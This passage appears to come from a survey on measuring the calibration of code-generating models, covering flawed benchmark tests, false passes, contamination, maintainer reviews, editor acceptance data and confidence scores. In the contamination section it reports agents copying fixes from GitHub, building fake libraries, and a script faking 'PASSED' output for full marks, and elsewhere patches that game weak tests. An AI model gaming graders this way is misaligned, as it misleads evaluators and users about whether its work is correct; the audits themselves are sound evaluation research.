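This is possible because models can pass some broken tasks. Some tasks are broken because their tests check too little, which makes them easier. These made up 4.1% of the benchmark in the agents' review and 9.4% in the engineers', or about 30 and 69 tasks, too few to account for all the surplus passes. The rest must come from tasks with overly strict tests or with vague or misleading prompts. An agent can pass a strict test if it happens to make the same choice as the original developers, and Aggarwal and Hu found that the leading submissions to Verified solved 31% of the flagged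 tasks on average. A model that solved every sound task on Pro and 31% of the broken ones would score about 79%.

Agents may also have copied the answers. Scale AI, which maintains Pro, later repaired the benchmark with Reflection AI. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one frontier model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those 351 tasks.

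Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, which is far more than 30%, but the two figures measure different things. For 228 of the 480, they repaired the grading setup or facts about the environment in the instructions. For instance, scripts that ran a whole repository's tests could run out of memory and fail a correct patch. In another 141, the tests relied on something the instructions did not state. Thirty-four had tests that were too weak, and Dan and colleagues discarded all but one of those.

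The new version has 642 tasks, and Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of them. The researchers found faulty tasks partly by examining Opus 5's failures, along with those of one other model, so the cleaned set may favour it slightly. But the result suggests that many of the leading agents' failures on the old version came from faulty tasks. Kaddour and colleagues, whose agents predicted far more successes than they achieved, took their 100 tasks from the old version, so some correct patches may have been graded as failures and some wrong ones as successes.

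Opus 5 fails only four tasks in V2, so the benchmark is too saturated to measure the calibration of the best models. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, fails about 82, which makes its calibration easier to measure.

### Passing patches that are wrong

Wang and colleagues examined 877 patches from three agents that had passed on Verified. They first ran all of each project's own tests, rather than only the test files that the pull request had changed, and found that 7.8% of the patches had broken something. They then built PatchDiff, which uses a language model to write tests that pass with the reference solution and fail with the agent's patch, or the reverse. It found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the patches.

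One of these patches addressed an issue in which SymPy wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation switched off. The agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. Ordinary points then worked and the tests passed, but SymPy would also accept points with imaginary coordinates.

Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and four right. They could not decide on the other 51 because the issues did not specify the intended behaviour. Counting only the certainly wrong patches, they estimated that 11% of all passing patches were incorrect. If all the undecided patches were also wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%.

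The software around the tests produces wrong labels too. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *UTBoost* that SWE-bench's log parser misread test results that spanned more than one line. When they repaired it, they found 79 wrong patches on Verified that had been counted as passes. They also had GPT-4o write extra tests. In one task from the plotting library seaborn, a curve-fitting function has to handle missing data in `x` and `y`, but the original test only covers the case where both have gaps. One agent's patch dropped the missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then had different lengths. It passed the original test but failed a new one in which only `x` had a gap.

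Two methods from 2026 go further, but they give different estimates of how often Verified accepts wrong patches. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) adds tests for code that the existing tests never reach, then generates plausible wrong patches and writes tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 19.8% of the passing patches from the top 30 agents, and the leader's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. *TestJack* rejected only 7.6% of 805 passing patches from one model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

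The agents differ, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the source of the expected outputs matters as well. *TestJack* describes a well-formed task as one in which

$$B(\text{tests}) \subseteq B(\text{request}) \subseteq B(\text{reference}),$$

where $B$ is the behaviour that each of them fixes. The tests check part of what the request demands, and the reference solution does everything the request demands plus some things that its author was free to choose. False passes come from the gap between the tests and the request. Tests written from the reference alone, as in *SWE-ABS*, may also penalize a patch for making a different free choice. *TestJack* therefore writes each new test from the request, keeps it only if the reference passes it, and has a second agent check that the request really demands the behaviour. (Pylint's `get_annotation` breaks the first inclusion, because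 the tests fix a name that the request leaves open.)

The share of passing patches on Verified that are wrong is therefore uncertain, with most estimates between about 8% and 20%. These estimates cover only incorrect behaviour, and a project's maintainers may refuse to merge a patch that behaves correctly.

### DeepSWE under audit

In May 2026, Datacurve published an audit of benchmark grading that used a model as the judge. Its main figures were 8.5% false passes and 24% false fails, but these alone do not show what they are percentages of. The claim that a third of trials were misgraded holds only if both are shares of all trials, in which case they add up to 32.5%. If instead 8.5% of incorrect patches passed and 24% of correct ones failed, the overall share of misgraded trials is between those two numbers, and would be about 16% with equal numbers of correct and incorrect patches. Datacurve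 sells coding data and was promoting its own benchmark, so the figures also need an independent check before anyone uses them to correct labels.

In *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) ran each of DeepSWE's 113 reference solutions through the benchmark's own tests, which took less than an hour and cost under a dollar. All 113 failed at first because Kim's machine lacked software that the grading needed. After he installed it, four still failed, even when he ran each one alone. The cause could be a broken task, a flaky test or a change in the environment, but a correct patch for one of these tasks may well fail too.

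*TestJack* found much more trouble in the other direction, rejecting 43.5% of 2,848 passing patches on DeepSWE. The rate was higher than on Pro (29.2%) or Verified (7.6%), even though Datacurve wrote DeepSWE's tests specifically to avoid the weakness of old ones. Long requests may be part of the reason, since they contain more requirements for a patch to miss. In one task, a test checked that one piece of compressed data was smaller than another. An agent's patch guaranteed this by cutting bytes off the end whenever the data was too big. This made the data invalid, but no test tried to decompress it.

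The 43.5% figure depends on how strictly the auditor reads the request. In a variant that required less work, *TestJack* took the tests that had exposed a violation in one patch and ran them on every other patch for the same task. This rejected 64% of the passing patches on DeepSWE, but the patch-by-patch audit confirmed only half of these rejections, mostly because the requests were unclear. A language model also carried out the whole audit, so the exact rate is less certain than the finding that DeepSWE's tests miss many violations.

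### Contamination and copied fixes

Stronger tests cannot detect contamination, because a patch memorized from training data is usually correct. OpenAI found strong signs of contamination on Verified by having GPT-5 question three other models about each task, over as many as 15 turns. Given only the identifier of the Django username task, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the old pattern, the new one and the line numbers of the change. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another fix word for word, and GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact condition added by a third. These cases show that the models had been trained on some of the solutions, but not how many of their passes depended on that training.

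A model that has memorized a project's history can also pass unfair tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. A model working only from the issue would probably fail a task like this.

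Training data can also contaminate tests on smaller projects. Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, tested GPT-4o and two smaller models on 212 changes to eight open-source projects, most of them written in C, and concluded that many of the successes repeated changes from the training data.

An agent with internet access can look up a solution instead of remembering it. When Dan and colleagues allowed network access, 32 of Opus 5's 642 runs contacted sites that host code, and 25 downloaded the repository they were supposed to be fixing. Blocking the network stopped this, but some agents that could not download a library then made a fake version of it outside their patch. Their code passed in the environment where they had worked but failed when Dan and colleagues applied the patch to a clean copy. In a deliberate test of the old grading setup,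 a script that replaced Python with a program printing "PASSED" got full marks without changing any source code.

### Newer benchmarks

Pro V2 and *SWEPatchTest* (2026) both appeared in October 2026. *SWEPatchTest* measures whether the tests that agents write accept correct patches and reject incorrect ones, using 619 tasks from Pro, DeepSWE and a multilingual version of SWE-bench. It counts a patch as correct if the patch passes the official tests, so mistakes in those tests also affect its results. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), from November, examines whether agents can keep building on their own code, and *SWE-Chain* and *SWE-Milestone* also use sequences of changes. Sequences are closer to ordinary development, but an early mistake can cause several later failures. A calibration study should therefore treat each sequence as one unit when calculating statistical uncertainty, or it will overstate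 its evidence.

### How to audit a benchmark before using it

These audits suggest a procedure, starting with the cheapest checks.

1. Run every reference solution and an empty patch through the grader. Each reference should pass and each empty patch should fail. If everything fails, suspect the setup first, as Kim did. Repeat the runs to find flaky tests (Wang and colleagues used 20 repetitions).
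2. Remove later changes from the repository's history, block the agent's access to the internet, and grade each patch in a clean copy of the environment.
3. Compare each request with its tests, listing everything the tests check that the request neither states nor implies. Two models from different companies can do the first pass. People should review what they flag, which took engineers about two hours per flagged task for Pro V2.
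4. Run strong agents and read their failures. This exposed 39 faulty tasks in Pro that comparing the text and tests had missed, because some flaws show up only when someone writes a reasonable solution that the tests reject.
5. Take a random sample of passing patches, run each project's full test suite on them, and look for violations of the request with new tests that the reference solution passes. If 100 passing patches turn out to be correct, the true share of false passes could still be about 3%.
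6. Correct the request if it omits something, and have an engineer who has not seen the solution implement the new version. Dan and colleagues dropped tasks with faulty tests rather than rewriting the tests to suit the request. Publish the list of dropped tasks, since removing them changes the mix of problems.
7. Compare results on tasks from before and after the end of the model's training data. If the model does much better on the older ones, report the newer ones separately, after checking that they are not simply harder.
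8. Regrade the stored patches of every model, and publish the old and new results side by side, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends.

For a calibration study, the sample for manual checking should include passes and failures at every level of confidence, and the people checking should not see the confidence scores. Rechecking only the surprising cases, such as failures with 95% confidence, makes any model look better calibrated than it is, because it corrects labels only where they conflict with the model's confidence.

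## Taking labels from developers and their work

Models write a lot of code that has no tests, and even good tests cannot show whether people would use the code. Researchers can instead get labels from developers, either by asking them to review programs or by recording what they do with generated code at work.

### Merge decisions by maintainers

A project's maintainers decide which changes enter it. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared maintainers' judgement with SWE-bench Verified's tests. Four active maintainers took part: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx, and one from the testing framework pytest. They reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed.

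The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub much as they normally would, but without the projects' automated checks. They weren't told who had written each change. They accepted each one or asked for revisions, gave their main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the change was to being mergeable.

They also reviewed 47 of the human-written reference solutions, which the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only about 68%. But on average they rated these changes 90% of the way to being mergeable, so most of the disagreement was probably about finishing touches. Merge labels are therefore noisy even for code known to be good enough.

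To adjust for this noise, METR divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. After the adjustment, the tests' pass rates were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than the merge rates, down from 34.9. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

The adjustment assumes that reviewers are as inconsistent about models' changes as about people's. It also relies on only 47 reviews, so the true acceptance rate for human changes could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 81%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so its larger gap may come from the project's standards or from that reviewer's strictness.

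Maintainers rejected changes that passed the tests mainly because the changes did not fix the issue, broke other code, or were poorly written, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The merge rate barely rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but many changes that would have failed the tests now failed only on quality. GPT-5 wrote code of substantially lower quality than the Anthropic models did.

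A calibration study should record these reasons separately. If a change passes the tests but doesn't fix the issue, the test label is a false pass. If a maintainer dislikes the style, the test label may be right about behaviour, and the two labels measure different things. The results also depend on the cut-off for success. When METR counted a change as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to mergeable, about 85% of the human changes succeeded, and the unadjusted gap shrank from 34.9 to 23.8 points.

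#### How often do the tests reject a mergeable change?

The 31 failing changes covered 27 issues, and the maintainers found only one issue (3.7%) where the tests had rejected a valid change. This rate is much lower than in OpenAI's audit, where 59.4% of 138 hard tasks had flawed tests or descriptions, but the two samples were chosen differently. OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model often failed, and METR's 31 changes came from a pilot and a later check rather than a random sample. Even in a random sample, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

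The two also measured different things, since a change can do what the issue asks, fail an unfair test, and still be too untidy to merge. Suppose half of the failing changes were on tasks with unfair tests, 61% of those were correct (the share that passed Aggarwal and Hu's looser tests), and maintainers would merge half of the correct ones. Then about 15% of the failing changes would be mergeable, or about four in 27, and a random sample of 27 would contain at most one mergeable change about 7% of the time. METR's result is a little low for this scenario but doesn't rule it out, so the 3.7% should not be used as the rate at which SWE-bench rejects correct code.

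METR also points out that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after review. Its label therefore measures whether a first draft is mergeable.

### Accepting, editing and cancelling suggestions

Maintainers' time is expensive, but a code editor can record millions of decisions automatically. Code completion shows a suggestion in grey text, and the developer presses Tab to accept it. De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026), in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, define three measures that JetBrains, a company that makes code editors, uses for its own tool:

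- The accept rate is the share of displayed suggestions that developers accept, about 31% at JetBrains.
- The cancel rate is the share that they explicitly dismiss, by pressing Escape, clicking the mouse or moving the cursor.
- The ratio of completed code is the share of all the characters written that came from suggestions.

A developer who keeps typing after seeing a suggestion has neither accepted nor cancelled it. De Moor and colleagues treat continued typing as a rejection when they train models to predict acceptance, but leave it out of the cancel rate because it is weaker evidence of whether the suggestion was annoying.

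Whether a developer accepts a suggestion is a poor label for whether the code is correct. Developers often accept code and put off checking it until later, which produces false passes. They may also ignore correct code because they were thinking about something else when it arrived, which produces false fails. De Moor and colleagues built a model that decides whether to request a suggestion, using information such as the developer's typing speed. In a live test on Kotlin, it blocked around 20% of requests, and the acceptance rate rose by a relative 2.7%. The model made its decision before any code was generated, so it must have been predicting acceptance from the developer's situation rather than the quality of the code.

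A second model hid suggestions that developers seemed unlikely to accept. It raised the accept rate by a relative 33% to 48% in three languages, while the ratio of completed code fell by 10% to 14%, though not statistically significantly. A tool can therefore improve its accept rate by showing fewer suggestions. Filtering also changes which suggestions get a label, so confidence scores that matched acceptance before filtering may not match it afterwards. De Moor and colleagues had to turn off their existing models to collect unbiased training data.

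What happens to the code after acceptance gives a finer label. Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?*, define a preserved ratio that compares the suggestion $s$ with the code $c$ that the developer ends up with:

$$Y = 1 - \frac{L(c, s)}{\max(|c|, |s|)}$$

$L$ is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. An unedited suggestion has a ratio of 1.

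A small edit that reverses a program's behaviour barely changes the preserved ratio, just as it barely changes textual similarity to a reference solution. Suppose a model writes the condition in `last_max` as `if best == -1 or xs[i] <= xs[best]:`, which finds the smallest element, and the developer changes `<` to `>`. The preserved ratio is still 0.97.

### Calibration inside the editor

Koohestani and colleagues used these labels in the largest test so far of whether a completion model's confidence predicts what developers do. They took 24.8 million suggestions that the editor had shown on about 760,000 devices in the first half of 2025. The suggestions came from Mellum, a JetBrains model with 4 billion parameters. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Because only 0.059% of the data were partial acceptances, they reduced the outcome to yes or no with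 a cut-off of 0.5, so the label was in effect acceptance. Developers accepted 26% of the suggestions.

They then adjusted the scores with Platt scaling, a simple form of recalibration. They fitted one version for everybody on about 20,000 code examples. Other versions kept learning from each person's decisions, either across all projects or separately for each project.

| Confidence score | ECE | Brier score | Skill score |
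|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 0.301 | 0.300 | −0.558 |
| One adjustment for everybody | 0.092 | 0.195 | −0.015 |
| One per person | 0.066 | 0.166 | 0.020 |
| One per person and project | 0.068 | 0.165 | 0.013 |

The general adjustment cut ECE by more than two thirds, but always predicting 26% would have given a slightly better Brier score. The adjustment mostly corrected the average level of the scores and did little to show which suggestions developers would accept. Separate adjustments for Java, Python and Kotlin gave no consistent improvement.

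Personal adjustments had slightly positive skill. Their benefit grew with activity, from 0.009 for the least active people to 0.024 for the most active. For people with little activity on a project, the project-specific version was worse than the constant forecast, with a skill of −0.040.

Low skill could mean that the model's token probabilities are only weakly related to whether the code is correct, or that developers' decisions depend heavily on things other than the code. Acceptance data alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but a researcher could do so by running tests on a sample of accepted and rejected suggestions and computing the skill score against both the test results and the developers' decisions. A third factor is that suggestions in the data for the general adjustment were scored by their similarity to existing code, not by whether anybody accepted them.

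Koohestani and colleagues also asked how an editor should display confidence, in work presented at the software engineering conference FSE in July 2026. Three designers proposed ideas, five developers discussed them in interviews, and 153 professional developers took a survey comparing two designs. One marked autocomplete suggestions, and the other highlighted doubtful lines in longer blocks of generated code. Both had median ratings of 3 out of 5 for usefulness, 3 for effect on trust and 2 for disruption. When asked to choose, 76 people (51.4%) preferred the highlighted blocks, 55 (37.2%) preferred the marked autocomplete and 17 (11.5%) wanted neither.

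The interviewed developers preferred explanations to numbers, and all of them wanted to set the warning thresholds themselves. The designs therefore used colours. The editor still needs calibrated probabilities to determine when a line should turn yellow.

### Labels for individual lines and tokens

Highlighting lines requires line-level labels, but a failed test shows only that a program is wrong somewhere. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) get finer labels by repairing the program and recording what the repair changed.

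Gros and Devanbu had GPT-4o and a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, attempt 1,775 problems from HumanEval+, MBPP+, LiveCodeBench and RepoCod, a set of functions from popular GitHub projects. When a program failed its tests, two stronger models, which could see details of the failures and any reference solution, tried to fix it with as few changes as possible. The researchers kept the smallest repair that passed, or compared the program with the reference solution if neither model succeeded. A token counts as correct if the repair keeps it and inserts nothing just before it, and a line is correct if all its tokens are.

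The repairs are much better than references for this purpose. On HumanEval+, the stronger models' repairs replaced 16% of the tokens in GPT-4o's failed programs on average, while falling back on the reference replaced 47%. The reference replaced more because it may solve the problem in a completely different way.

Even a minimal repair is not always unique. `from_zero` has two one-line fixes, starting `best` at `xs[0]` or changing the condition to `if i == 0 or x > best:`, and they mark different lines as wrong. LiveCodeBench adds a selection problem because it has no reference solutions to use when a repair fails. The stronger models repaired only 293 of GPT-4o's 694 failed programs there, and Gros and Devanbu dropped the rest, so the hardest errors are missing from the data.

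They compared several confidence scores against these labels. The skill scores below are for lines that GPT-4o wrote:

| Source of the confidence score | All tasks, unadjusted | All tasks, adjusted | RepoCod only, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the line | −0.34 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Agreement with five more samples | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o's own estimate for each line | −0.18 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
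| Probe on a small model | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations. Here, the activations came from a half-billion-parameter model processing GPT-4o's code. The probe did well when its training data resembled the test data. On RepoCod, the most realistic dataset, a probe trained only on the other three datasets did much worse, and agreement between samples did best.

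### Judges tuned on workflow outcomes

Companies increasingly use a language model to decide which agent-written changes deserve a reviewer's attention. *AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tunes such judges on labels its development process already produces, which record whether tests passed and whether a change landed (entered the codebase) or its owners abandoned it. The paper uses "calibration" to mean rewriting the judge's prompt until its verdicts agree with these labels, which does not make any probability accurate.

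They measure agreement with Scott's $\pi$, which corrects for chance:

$$\pi = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

$A_o$ is the observed agreement, and $A_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, based on how common each verdict is in the judge's answers and the labels combined. The test set had 72 passes and 13 failures. A judge that always answered "pass" would agree with 85% of the labels, but $A_e$ would be 0.86, so $\pi$ would be −0.08.

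The labels in this set came from hidden tests, and the judge could compare each change with the version that engineers had shipped. Tuning raised $\pi$ from 0.36 to 0.60. The judge caught 64% of the failures, up from 50%, and 68% of its "fail" verdicts were right, up from 42%.

Labels from merging and abandoning are less reliable. Teams abandon changes that duplicate other work, and bots close changes that have gone stale. AutoRefine therefore adds a second model, the teacher, which receives the judge's input plus the outcome and sets aside any example whose outcome it cannot explain. On 512 changes from an agent that makes code run faster, the teacher set aside 60% of those abandoned after review, 32% of those abandoned as drafts and 5.5% of those merged.

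To test the teacher, Shahidi and colleagues took 185 of these changes and flipped a quarter of the labels at random. The teacher set aside 13 of the 24 landed changes mislabeled "abandoned", but also 16 of the 73 changes correctly labeled "abandoned". It was much worse at finding false passes, and set aside only 3 of the 22 abandoned changes mislabeled "landed". Overall, the share of wrong labels fell from 24.9% to 20.4%. A calibration study that relied on this cleaning would remove mostly false failures, which would make the model look more accurate than it is.

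Tuning Meta's deployed judge on the remaining labels raised $\pi$ from 0.16 to 0.51 on 17 recent changes held out from the tuning, although with so few changes the true improvement could be close to zero. On 16 changes from an older version of the agent's workflow, $\pi$ fell from 0.50 to −0.02, so the judge needs new labels whenever the agent changes.

In one of the experiments, two teams of engineers judged 56 changes from the title, summary and code alone, spending about five minutes on each. Of the 36 changes that had failed hidden tests, one team missed 33 and the other 32. Across both teams, 54% of the ratings for these 36 changes were "correct" and 36% were "undecidable". Reviewers under these conditions would produce many false passes, and probably more if they had no "undecidable" option.

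### Developers' forecasts of their own results

Researchers can measure developers' confidence in a program they built with a model in much the same way as they measure the model's confidence. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) gave 72 people one of two Python tasks, suggesting meeting times or checking whether requests for resources could be met. The participants all used ChatGPT-4o and wrote at least five tests. They then predicted which of five ranges their program's pass rate on 33 hidden tests would fall into, and Onagh and Nayebi subtracted the actual pass rate from the midpoint of that range.

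A third of the participants started coding straight away. Another third first filled in a short template with the goal, inputs, outputs and acceptance criteria. The rest wrote a full specification, including edge cases, rules for ties and things the program must never do. After submitting, everyone received a new requirement, revised their program and made a second forecast.

| Before coding | Hidden tests passed | First forecast minus result | Second forecast minus result |
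|---|---|---|---|
| No specification | 35% | +22.8 points | +22.7 points |
| Short template | 40% | +5.7 points | −17.4 points |
| Full specification | 66% | −22.2 points | −18.2 points |

Onagh and Nayebi conclude that full specifications improve calibration, but the first forecasts were about as far off with full specifications as without them, only too low instead of too high. The average forecast fell from roughly 58% without a specification to 43% with a full one, even though the programs got much better. Writing down every edge case seems to have made people more aware of what could go wrong without showing them how much the model had got right.

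The hidden tests also covered "plausible domain rules" that the task descriptions did not state, so some of the early overconfidence may reflect requirements participants could not have known. The forecasts covered only the share of tests a program would pass. In the first round, only one of the 72 programs passed all 33 tests, so treating a forecast of 58% as the chance that a program was correct would have been far too optimistic.

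### Security as a separate label

Neither hidden tests nor a quick review reliably reveals whether code is safe from attackers, so security needs its own label. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, from June 2026, runs two sets of tests on each program and defines

$$y^{\text{sec}} = y^{\text{func}} \wedge \neg\, y^{\text{vuln}}.$$

A program is secure if it passes the functional tests and none of the prepared attacks succeeds. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next each wrote 12,000 programs for 100 Python tasks and then estimated the probability that each program was secure.

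| Model | ECE | Insecure, with confidence of 0.8 or more | ECE on working programs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.46 | 33.9% | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.25 | 17.5% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0.41 | 38.3% | 0.29 |

The middle column gives shares of all programs, and the insecure share is higher among high-confidence programs alone. Only about 14% of GPT-4o-mini's programs were secure, so even if all of them scored 0.8 or more, at least 70% of its high-confidence programs would be insecure.

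Part of this overconfidence comes from a mismatch between the question and the label. Each model was told to assume that the code passed its functional tests, but every broken program was labeled insecure. About 36% of GPT-4o-mini's programs worked and 14% were labeled secure, so roughly 39% of the working ones were secure. A model that answered the question perfectly might average 39% confidence and look overconfident by 25 points. Leaving out broken programs, as in the last column of the table, removes the mismatch and lowers ECE by 31% to 39%, but much of the overconfidence remains.

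All three models were even worse calibrated when they estimated functional correctness, with an ECE 0.15 to 0.53 higher than for security. The study's explanation is that a dangerous function call is visible in the code, while a missing library or a quirk of the test environment is not.

Calibration got worse in real repositories. On 125 tasks that asked for a patch to a known vulnerability, average ECE was between 0.70 and 0.73 for the three models. The label again mixes two problems, because a patch that does not compile counts as insecure. Among patches that did compile, ECE was still about 0.5.

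The label also depends on which attacks the testers try. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a Northwestern University study that tested coding agents on 112 real security bugs. Many benchmarks accept a patch if the input that used to crash the program no longer does. The newest Claude model in the study stopped the crash about 90% of the time, but passed the tests that the projects' maintainers had written for the real fix only about 61% of the time. One patch for a PHP bug stopped the crash by raising an error on any unusual input, which also broke calls that PHP is supposed to handle. The stricter tests also failed one correct fix, because a test that the agent had added clashed with the maintainers' test file.

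## Obtaining a confidence score

Besides labels, a calibration measurement needs a confidence score for each program. A researcher can derive the score from a single output, using its token probabilities, the model's own estimate that the program is correct, or the model's internal activations. With several outputs for the same task, a researcher can also check whether the programs behave alike. This takes more compute but has usually ranked programs better.

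### Token probabilities

The average token probability is one of several ways to summarise a program's tokens. Another is their product,

$$p_{\text{tot}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(\tau_i),$$

which shrinks with length, so a long program scores near zero even if it is right. The geometric mean, $p_{\text{tot}}^{1/n}$, corrects for length. The minimum uses only the least likely token.

Suppose a line has 20 tokens, 19 of them with probability 0.99 and one, perhaps a comparison operator, with probability 0.3. The average is 0.96 and the geometric mean is 0.93, so the doubtful token lowers both only slightly. The product is 0.25 and the minimum is 0.3.

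All four summaries ignore the tokens that the model could have written instead. Bouchard and colleagues also tested a score that takes these into account. At each position it rescales the probabilities of the $K$ likeliest tokens to sum to 1, which gives $q_1, \dots, q_K$, and computes

$$1 - \frac{-\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k \log q_k}{\log K}.$$

The result is 1 if a single token has all the probability and 0 if all $K$ tokens are equally likely. The lowest value in the program was the best of the token-based scores tested in 12 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

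Token probabilities take almost no extra computation, but the provider has to return them. Sharma and David noted in 2025 that OpenAI did not return them for its newest models.

### Asking the model

The simplest alternative is to show the model the task and its program and ask how likely the program is to be correct. This works with any model, because the answer is ordinary text. Bouchard and colleagues offered the model six options, from "No chance" (0%) to "Almost certain" (100%).

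Another approach is to ask the model whether the program is correct and use the probability it gives to the token "True". This requires token probabilities, but only for one short answer. The method comes from Kadavath and colleagues, who reported in 2022 that large models could judge many of their own answers well, though they worked mainly on questions in natural language.

A model may spread its probability over other replies, such as "true" in lower case or "Yes". Spiess and colleagues therefore also computed a normalised version,

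$$\frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False})}.$$

If "True" has probability 0.3 and "False" has 0.1, the raw score is 0.3 and the normalised one is 0.75.

A prompt can also ask the model not to answer when it is unsure. Rathnasuriya and Yang told four open models to answer only if they were more than 95% confident and otherwise to write "I don't know", which would carry no penalty. The models tended to write code anyway. For example, OpenCoder was asked to check whether a number is the difference of two squares, and it wrote a program that checks for a sum of two squares.

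### Raw scores from three older models

Spiess and colleagues compared these scores on three tasks: writing a function, completing a line and repairing a one-line bug. The functions came from HumanEval and 880 MBPP problems, and the lines came from the 1,988 DyPyBench functions. The bugs were real Java bugs, 120 from Defects4J and 3,000 from ManySStuBs4J. ManySStuBs4J has no tests, so a repair to one of its bugs counted as correct only if it matched the developers' fix exactly. GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2-16B each generated one solution per problem, always choosing the most likely next token.

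The table below shows the ECE for GPT-3.5 without any adjustment, with the skill score in brackets. The column headings show the share of programs that were correct.

| Confidence score | Line completion (33%) | HumanEval (65%) | MBPP (72%) | Defects4J (19%) | ManySStuBs4J (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of token probabilities | 0.15 (−0.03) | 0.63 (−1.70) | 0.71 (−2.50) | 0.28 (−0.63) | 0.25 (−0.50) |
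| Average token probability | 0.46 (−0.87) | 0.23 (−0.18) | 0.14 (−0.09) | 0.73 (−3.39) | 0.69 (−2.94) |
| Stated number | 0.42 (−0.92) | 0.22 (−0.24) | 0.17 (−0.17) | 0.60 (−2.72) | 0.53 (−2.09) |
| Probability of "True" | 0.16 (−0.13) | 0.37 (−0.47) | 0.38 (−0.64) | 0.04 (0.05) | 0.04 (−0.01) |
| Probability of "True", normalised | 0.15 (−0.15) | 0.19 (0.01) | 0.16 (−0.11) | 0.24 (−0.30) | 0.23 (−0.34) |

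Across the three models, the two token-based scores had an ECE between 0.09 and 0.73. The probability of "True" had an ECE as low as 0.02, for Codex on ManySStuBs4J. No score in this comparison had a skill above about 0.05, so a user would nearly always have done as well or better by assuming the base rate.

Most of the variation in ECE has little to do with how well the scores separate correct programs from incorrect ones. If GPT-3.5's average token probability was too high throughout, its mean on each dataset equals its ECE plus the share of programs that are correct. That mean would be between 0.79 and 0.92 on every dataset, although the share correct ranges from 19% to 72%. The average's ECE is lowest on MBPP because the largest share of programs passes there. The product of the token probabilities is too low instead. For whole functions it is close to zero, so its ECE (0.63 and 0.71)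 is nearly equal to the share correct (65% and 72%).

The same thing happens with a much better model. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Bouchard and colleagues found that the geometric mean had an ECE of only 0.015 on Python contest problems, where 91% of programs passed. On database queries, where 45% passed, its ECE was 0.521. The AUC was poor in both cases, at 0.58 and 0.53.

The best skill score in the table, 0.05 on Defects4J, comes from 120 bugs, of which GPT-3.5 fixed 23. Spiess and colleagues looked at the repair results more closely and found that no score was well calibrated.

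Adding similar examples to the prompt helped more than changing the formula. For line completion, Spiess and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 five earlier completions, each labelled as correct or incorrect, before asking about a new one. Randomly chosen examples lowered the skill of the normalised "True" score from −0.15 to −0.29. Examples similar to the new task raised it to 0.08, above every score in the table. This method requires a store of labelled completions, which a team could build by logging test results.

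### How well token-based scores rank programs

Recalibration cannot fix a score that ranks programs badly. To test ranking, Rathnasuriya and Yang computed 17 measures for each program their models generated, including token probabilities, entropy, textual similarity between samples, and ratings by a model judge.

The best measure varied across pairs of model and benchmark, and its AUC on HumanEval+ and MBPP+ was between 0.60 and 0.70. For QwenCoder on HumanEval+, the best measure compares the program's probability with and without the prompt (0.681), but the same measure was near chance for CodeLlama (0.506) and OpenCoder (0.503). The two judge-based measures ranged from 0.51 to 0.63. Another six measures, taken before the model wrote any code, mostly fell between 0.52 and 0.62, although one reached 0.70 for CodeLlama.

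On BigCodeBench, two of the models were more confident in their failing programs than in their passing ones. These were CodeLlama and QwenCoder, whose mean token probability was 0.920 for failing programs and 0.897 for passing ones. The least likely tokens didn't help identify failures either. Over the bottom 10% of tokens in each program, CodeLlama's mean probability was 0.730 for failing programs and 0.602 for passing ones.

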